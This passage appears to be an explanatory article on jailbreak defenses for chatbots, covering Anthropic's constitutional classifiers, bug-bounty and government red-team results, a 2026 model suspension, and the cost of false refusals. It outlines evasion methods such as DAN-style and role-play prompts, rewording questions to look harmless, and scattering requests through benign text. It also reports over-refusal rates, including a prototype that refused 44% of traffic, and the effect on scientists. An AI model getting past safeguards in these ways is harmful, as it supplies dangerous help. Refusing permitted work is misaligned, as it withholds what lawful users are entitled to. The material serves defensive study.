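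A language model without refusal training then writes requests of every kind on the list, along with harmful and harmless replies. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these examples, rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and uses a model to generate more attacks. It trains the classifiers on the results and on harmless text from contractors. If a new threat appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

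The first system had two classifiers. One checked the user's input, and the other checked the reply as the model wrote it. After each token, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete reply was to be harmful, and the system cut the reply off if the estimate passed a threshold. This classifier did not see the user's prompt, so a DAN-style prompt could get the model to answer without influencing the check on its answer.

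### The 2025 tests

Anthropic first tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak through HackerOne, a company that runs programs paying people to find security flaws. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). They submitted 113 reports, and none got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gave.

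DAN-style prompts were among the common techniques, but the best-scoring reports mostly relied on rewording the questions until they seemed harmless, or on eliciting very long replies that scored points with the automated grader. Sharma and colleagues think many of these replies were less useful than their scores suggest.

The prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a usable product. Anthropic built a more permissive version with rules about chemical weapons and tested it on thousands of computer-generated jailbreak prompts. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the paper, 86% of the prompts succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers added. The team had already discarded prompts that failed on an unrestricted model, so 86% is not the success rate of a typical jailbreak found online.

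The improved classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. This increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a Claude model protected by the classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Almost 14,000 people tried, and nobody succeeded in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total. Anthropic estimates that the 339 people who got past at least one question spent a combined 3,700 hours on the challenge.

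Role-play was one of the successful strategies. Participants often put it in the system prompt, which an API customer controls, so the caller's text still mattered despite the filter. But the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could check their answers with an automated grader, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could fix weaknesses as they appeared.

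### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a request through harmless text, or have the model disguise its reply so that it made sense only alongside the question. The team therefore replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply together with the conversation before it.

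This took more computation, so the final system begins with a linear probe, which applies a simple formula to numbers that the chat model already computes while writing. The probe adds almost no computation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combined the two scores with nearly equal weight.

In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got the chatbot to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model.

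| System | Added computing cost, compared with the older system | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the extra compute the older system needed, not of the compute needed to run the model. If the older system added about 24% to the model's compute, as in 2025, the new one would add less than 1%.

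Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious jailbreak and no universal one. Testers of the two-classifier version found five serious jailbreaks in 569,000 attempts. Chance could easily produce this difference, so it is uncertain whether the final system is more secure. The bounty program also found no universal jailbreak in the two-classifier version, but experts outside the program found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

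Cunningham and colleagues compare the new design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Most of that improvement did not come from the new design, because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced a stronger attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that it got between 92% and 100% of a set of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's deployed classifiers, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its usual score on scientific questions under the attack. Two earlier ways around the classifiers had cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a science test from 74% to 49% and 32%. An attacker with enough skill and money can now apparently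 avoid that loss, though the classifiers still stop most of the simpler methods.

### What a small error rate adds up to

Suppose a provider receives a million harmless requests a day and its filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of them:

1,000,000 × 0.0005 = 500 wrongly blocked requests a day

Anthropic's 0.05% figure counts all refused requests, some of them presumably harmful, so the number of harmless requests refused would be somewhat lower. With a million harmless requests a day, the filter would block 3,800 at a rate of 0.38% and 440,000 at the prototype's rate of 44%.

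Even when a filter works well, most of the requests it blocks can be harmless, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a filter receives a million harmless requests and ten dangerous ones. If it blocks all ten dangerous requests and 500 harmless ones, 98% of the blocked requests are mistakes. A provider may accept that many mistakes to stop someone making a nerve agent, but they wouldn't be justified just to stop someone getting a chatbot to swear.

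Filtering twenty more subjects would add 10,000 wrong blocks a day if each filter blocked a different 0.05% of harmless requests. The rate would probably be higher in many subjects, because forbidden and permitted requests look more alike. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to purify a nerve agent, but many novelists write violent scenes.

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes the classifiers as focused narrowly on specific harms. They don't cover much of what people asked DAN for, such as insults, political opinions and crude jokes, which is left to refusal training. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the head of the UK AI Security Institute's red team explains that this can cause confusion. A new model may look robust in its developer's safety report, and then users quickly post examples of its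 toxic output. The report and the examples can both be accurate, because the developer has focused on a small set of very harmful requests.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 trends report compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. Finding a jailbreak took 10 minutes for the first system, using a publicly known weakness, and more than 7 hours for the second, where the tester had to develop a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

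It had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The improvement from 10 minutes to 7 hours was measured on two systems and in one heavily defended subject, biology. The institute found jailbreaks much more easily in other subjects, and some recent systems still fell to basic, widely available methods. More capable models were not reliably safer. In a public competition, a model's score on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defenses.

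The 2026 results concern cybersecurity. The institute developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including those that required the model to take a series of actions. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it knew about, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

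Experts have more time and skill than most attackers, so FAR.AI tested what publicly documented methods could do. It combined more than 60 known techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on over three quarters of the harmful requests in one field. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release, reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 on the other two models without finding any.

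xAI's own tests had found that Grok 4.5 complied with only 0.73% of forbidden requests under a range of jailbreaks. A systematic search for combinations that work is evidently a much harder test than a fixed set of prompts. FAR.AI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and GPT-5.6 shows why. The model withstood all 1,500 attacks, yet the institute's experts had broken its cyber safeguards repeatedly before launch.

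### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A suspected jailbreak also prompted the US Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026, to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to all users three days earlier and limited Mythos 5 to partners in its Glasswing program. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limit certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

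The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check every user, so it shut off both models for everyone.

API customers also lost access when the provider withdrew Fable 5, so using an independent frontend didn't help. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. That evening, Willison (2026) ran a program that sent Fable 5 a greeting through the API about once a minute. The model replied until shortly before 9:59 p.m., when the API returned an error message that the model was unavailable, with a suggestion to use Opus 4.8.

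The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. McCann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that the suspension lasted 19 days and that the models came back with new safeguards and changes to access.

### Restricting who can use the strongest models

A provider can see from an ordinary account who pays, but not necessarily who is typing or what citizenship they hold. Anthropic had begun checking IDs two months before the order, but the checks evidently covered too few users to separate foreigners from US citizens.

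By late 2026, providers were reserving some of their strongest models for approved customers, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI with GPT-6 Rosalind Research and its Daybreak cybersecurity program.

OpenAI asks developers to send end-user identifiers, but these are a weaker measure because they do not verify a person's identity and depend on the developer to assign them honestly. Operators of relays, which already defeat account bans, have little reason to assign them honestly.

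Recent cybersecurity tests help explain the restrictions. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 worth of tokens. The institute tested the model without the public version's cyber guardrails, so the result indicates the hacking ability those guardrails have to block. A universal jailbreak could expose much of that ability. The universal jailbreaks found in GPT-5.6 appeared not to reduce its performance on public hacking tests, according to Penligent.

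### The cost to lawful users

A filter's average error rate can hide a much higher rate for scientists. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on questions about chemistry, and the first probe that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. If half of the 500 daily mistakes fell on 5,000 questions about chemistry and biology, the filter would wrongly block 5% of those questions, a hundred times the overall rate.

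Anthropic has responded mainly by describing permitted science in more detail. After the prototype, it greatly expanded the list of harmless content, one of several changes that reduced refusals. A provider can also approve access for verified laboratories, giving them answers that it withholds from the public. Approved access suits researchers at established institutions better than students or independent scientists, who may struggle to prove that they need the information.

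Filtering all traffic also affects privacy, even for people who use an independent frontend to keep their conversations on their own computer. An automated check can run without a person reading the conversation or the provider keeping it. But Anthropic has suggested also investigating users who repeatedly set off the classifiers. This could help it find and fix a new jailbreak quickly, but it could also lead it to investigate a toxicologist or a crime writer. Identity checks increase the privacy risk because they attach a name to the flagged messages.

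Anthropic limited its use of private data by getting the harmless examples for its 2025 classifiers from contractors instead of users' conversations. It still used real conversations to measure how often the finished system refused.

### Models that no provider can filter

The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that these defenses do not work for open-weight models, because users can switch off a classifier and cheaply remove refusal training. A determined user who is blocked by a filter on Claude can therefore switch to an open model, if one is capable enough for the task.

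The institute responds that strong safeguards on the best models still give defenders time to prepare. It calls the delay before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available an "adaptation buffer". The delay seems to be short for cybersecurity. In 2026 the institute found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

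Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so an open model never learns it. In October 2026 the institute reported that this worked well on open-weight biological models and did little damage to their other abilities. But the protection may not last if someone trains the model further.
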